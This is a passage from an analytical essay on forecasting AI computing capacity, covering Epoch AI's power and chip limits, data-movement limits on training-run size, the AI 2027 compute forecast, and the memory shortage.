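| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ – 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion – 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ – 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips.

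Epoch AI's power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s and needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power required by a factor of 24, so it rises about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

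On the supply side, Epoch AI expected the capacity of US data centres to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. One company might control a third of that and devote 80% of its share to a single training run, which gives about 8 gigawatts. The central estimates of supply and demand are close, so a modest error in either could reverse the conclusion.

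The study projected that chip production would grow by 30–100% a year. High-bandwidth memory and packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor, would limit growth more than the supply of processor dies. In the median case, 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for training, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Separate estimates for each resource show which one needs attention and let a forecaster update one without redoing the rest. In *AI in 2030* (2025), Epoch AI again judged continued growth feasible and listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, it added construction time as a constraint. A company can't use available power and chips until its data centre is ready. xAI built its 300-megawatt Colossus data centre in 122 days, but a site of more than a gigawatt can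 take several years.

The 2024 study also found that companies could fairly easily expand the bandwidth between data centres. But none of its four limits covers bandwidth within a data centre, and too little of it can reduce the efficiency of much smaller runs.

### Why very large training runs lose efficiency

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that a three-month training run on H100s starts to lose efficiency above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They set the limit where chips fall below 80% of the speed a single chip can sustain. Larger runs remain possible, but the chips spend more time waiting for data.

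Training proceeds in batches of text. For each batch, the chips calculate how the model's weights should change and update them before starting the next. Completing a larger run in the same three months takes more chips, which have to divide the work on each batch. Each chip can take part of the batch, part of each layer's matrices, or some of the layers. In mixture-of-experts models, chips can also hold different experts.

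Any way of dividing the work among chips gives each one smaller matrices to multiply. Halving the sides of the matrices cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data by only a factor of four, so the arithmetic intensity halves. An H100 using 8-bit numbers needs matrices of about 900 by 900 to reach its full arithmetic speed. The matrices must be much larger when chips exchange results between servers, because these connections are slower than a chip's own memory.

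Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treated a server with eight H100s as one large chip. From their figures, the smallest piece of work that keeps such a server fully busy takes about 104 microseconds. For a dense model, their limit then becomes

largest efficient run = (1/480) × (b/L × t/τ)² FLOP,

where b is the number of tokens in a batch, L the number of layers, t the length of the run and τ the time for the smallest piece, with both times in seconds. With 4 million tokens, 100 layers, three months and 104 microseconds, this gives about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A larger batch gives the chips more work to share, while more layers mean more steps that have to follow one another. The expression is squared because a model with twice as many weights also needs about twice as much text, so training it takes four times as many calculations.

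The limit for the older A100 is higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. An H100 server has 3.2 times the arithmetic throughput of an A100 server but only about twice the memory and network bandwidth. The smallest piece of work it can do efficiently therefore takes longer, 104 microseconds instead of 89. If a designer doubled the arithmetic throughput and left all bandwidths unchanged, the formula would lower the limit 16-fold. The new chip would still train a given model at least as fast as the old one, since it could match the old chip at half its own speed, but the extra arithmetic throughput would help little in very large runs.

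Latency sets a second limit, which more chips cannot overcome. Starting a multiplication on a chip and exchanging the result with other chips takes at least about 9 microseconds. Each batch passes through 100 layers with two multiplications each, first forwards to process the text and then backwards to calculate the changes to the weights. These 400 steps take at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months allow about 2.2 billion batches, or 8.6 quadrillion tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, the usual ratio for efficient training, the largest possible model has 430 trillion weights. Training it takes six calculations per weight per token, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in total.

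Better hardware would raise the point where efficiency falls. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips in the same server, has several times the bandwidth of the network between servers.

| H100 system | Dense-model limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| A tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink bandwidth between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Both, with unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ |

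Faster links alone would bring Epoch AI's projected run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP within the efficient range. Nvidia already sold a system with faster links between servers, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that it could support runs of about 10³⁰ FLOP. Developers could therefore exceed the limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by spending more on networks.

Batch size could matter even more. Each batch gives an estimate of how the weights should change, and beyond a certain size, more text hardly improves that estimate. The limits above apply if the useful batch size grows slowly as models improve, as the authors assumed. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported much faster growth, which would raise the limit by five orders of magnitude, to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The authors considered this rather optimistic, but the increase is larger than the effect of any hardware change they examined. Wider models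 with fewer layers would also help, but the authors found little research on how much quality such models would lose.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid AI progress, published in April 2025. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean expected the speed of each unit of chip area to grow 1.35-fold a year and the total area produced to grow 1.65-fold a year.

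Dean counted memory among the limits on production. He first expected HBM and packaging capacity to double every year, then lowered the growth to 1.65 times a year because newer products are harder to make, such as HBM stacks with 16 dies instead of 8. He did not expect processor dies to limit production before 2028.

Dean measured the capacity of the scenario's AI research systems in memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, because they would spend most of their time in decode. He imagined a large chip for 2027 with 17.8 TB of memory, the arithmetic throughput of 100 H100s and the bandwidth of 200. A model with 10 trillion 4-bit weights takes up 5 TB, and Dean set aside 11 TB for the key-value caches of 440 copies working at once. Reading all 16 TB for every token at 720 TB/s gives each copy 45 tokens a second. If ten of these chips share one model and run only ten copies, each copy gets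 1,350 tokens a second. A forecast in H100-equivalents of arithmetic would not show this choice between many slow copies and a few fast ones.

| | Dean's forecast | Measured or announced |
|---|---|---|
| World total around the end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 18 | over 15 |
| Growth in new capacity per year, 2024–2026 | 2.2- to 2.3-fold | about 2.5-fold |
| Rubin, 16-bit throughput (trillion FLOP/s) | 6,000 | 4,000 |
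| Rubin, bandwidth (TB/s) | 19.2 | 22 |

The growth rate of 2.5 is from Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page and covers chips sold each quarter, so the forecast beside it is Dean's for yearly production, not his world total. Both forecasts of quantity were fairly accurate. However, Dean overestimated the arithmetic throughput of Nvidia's Rubin by half, and the chip has more bandwidth than he expected for an enlarged version in 2027. A prediction of machine balance based on his figures would therefore have made bandwidth much scarcer relative to arithmetic than it is.

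Production of other AI chips has also grown quickly. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Dean estimated that the world had produced that much in all of 2023.

The *AI 2027* team has since updated its forecasts of AI progress in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports that the team's expected dates had become slightly earlier. The team's model again combines hardware and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute, to express the computation needed to automate programming.

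### The memory shortage in the forecasts

None of these forecasts predicted the shortage of ordinary memory. Epoch AI came closest, writing in 2024 that manufacturers had sold nearly all their HBM until 2026 and that much of the growth in HBM came from factory capacity that had been making other DRAM. It used this to estimate how many AI chips the industry could build, but did not consider the effect on buyers of other DRAM.

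Dean's production figures also pointed towards a shortage. He expected manufacturers to make the equivalent of 5.5 million H100-sized chips in 2024 and 16 million in 2026. If each chip has 80 GB of HBM in 2024 and 96 GB in 2026 (half the memory of a two-die B200), annual HBM use rises by 1.1 billion GB between those years. HBM needs three times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM per gigabyte, so the increase takes up capacity that could have made 3.3 billion GB of ordinary DRAM. That is enough for about 410 million phones with 8 GB each, a third of the phones sold in 2025. Memory makers could have avoided the shortage by expanding fast enough, but the calculation would have given a forecaster reason to check whether they planned to.

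Dean instead expected the cost of owning an H100-equivalent to fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027. He and Epoch AI were estimating how much computing AI companies would have, and the shortage made those estimates only slightly less accurate because AI companies outbid other buyers. The same forecasts would have misled someone trying to predict the price of a cheap phone.

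### Five years of AI capacity, projected two ways

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 projects the world's AI capacity for 2027. Between the V100 of 2017 and the H100 of 2022, 16-bit throughput rose 7.9-fold and memory bandwidth 3.7-fold. The forecaster expects both trends to continue and the number of chips in use to grow by 65% a year, or 12-fold in five years. Total capacity would then grow 97-fold if measured by throughput, but 46-fold if measured by bandwidth.

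How much more work the chips can do depends on the workload. Suppose that on a 2022 chip, arithmetic limits a training-heavy workload for 90% of its time and memory limits it for the other 10%, and that these shares are reversed for a decode-heavy workload. A 2027 chip speeds up the arithmetic-limited part 7.9 times and the memory-limited part 3.7 times. A training-heavy job that takes 100 hours on the 2022 chip would then take 90/7.9 + 10/3.7, or about 14 hours, and a decode-heavy job of the same length would take 10/7.9 + 90/3.7, or about 25 hours. The table also includes the growth in the number of chips.

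| | Training-heavy | Decode-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in work done | 87-fold | 48-fold |
| Projection from throughput (97-fold) | 11% too high | 102% too high |
| Projection from bandwidth (46-fold) | 48% too low | 5% too low |

Each number works well for one workload but is off by a factor of about two for the other. The 12-fold growth in chip count has a larger effect than the choice between the two numbers.

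These percentages assume that both trends continue, but they did not. Extending both trends for four years, the forecaster would have expected a single chip to have 5.2 times the H100's throughput and 2.9 times its bandwidth. Rubin has 4.0 times the throughput and 6.6 times the bandwidth, so the throughput projection was too high by a factor of 1.3 and the bandwidth projection was too low by a factor of 2.3. The forecaster would also have expected a machine balance of about 540 FLOP per byte, but Rubin's is 182.

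### The case for a single number

Rubin illustrates a good argument for simple forecasts. Chip designers know what their customers run and can provide more bandwidth when it becomes scarce, so the gap between two resources need not keep growing at its past rate. Moravec had made a similar argument about the memory in home computers. The price of an AI chip also includes its HBM. If extra memory makes the chip more expensive, FLOP per dollar falls, and a forecast based on it includes some of the cost of keeping the resources in balance.

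Programmers also adapt by choosing batch sizes, number formats and model designs that suit the available chips, as they did with batching and smaller key-value caches. A forecast that holds software constant while the hardware changes will exaggerate the effect of any bottleneck.

Spending has also mattered more than improvements in each chip. Dean expected FLOP per dollar to grow about 1.4-fold a year, while Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. That spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Over such a period, a forecaster who gets spending right can be roughly correct despite a sizeable error about hardware.

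More detailed models have their own sources of error. The limit in the data-movement formula depends on the fourth power of network bandwidth, so a 20% error in bandwidth changes the limit by about a factor of two. The top of Epoch AI's range for chip supply in 2030 is 20 times the bottom. A detailed model can also include a limit that later disappears. One reader of *The case for fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* asked what would happen to the *AI 2027* forecast if new chip designs no longer needed HBM.

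These are strong arguments for using one number to forecast the total training compute of companies with growing budgets. They are weaker for the cost of running models, where the sensitivity example gives a twofold error, and they don't help explain who will run short of memory. The single number also doesn't have to be FLOP/s. Epoch AI's index for running AI models combines several resources, though someone has to decide how much weight each gets.

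The argument from spending holds only while budgets keep growing. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Dean's figures imply a similar slowdown if spending stops rising. He expected the leading company's computing capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. With flat spending, it would grow only 1.4-fold a year, from improvements in FLOP per dollar, and would take about two years to double instead of seven months. The company could then no longer make up for a bandwidth shortage by buying many more chips each year, so errors about individual hardware resources would affect the forecast more.
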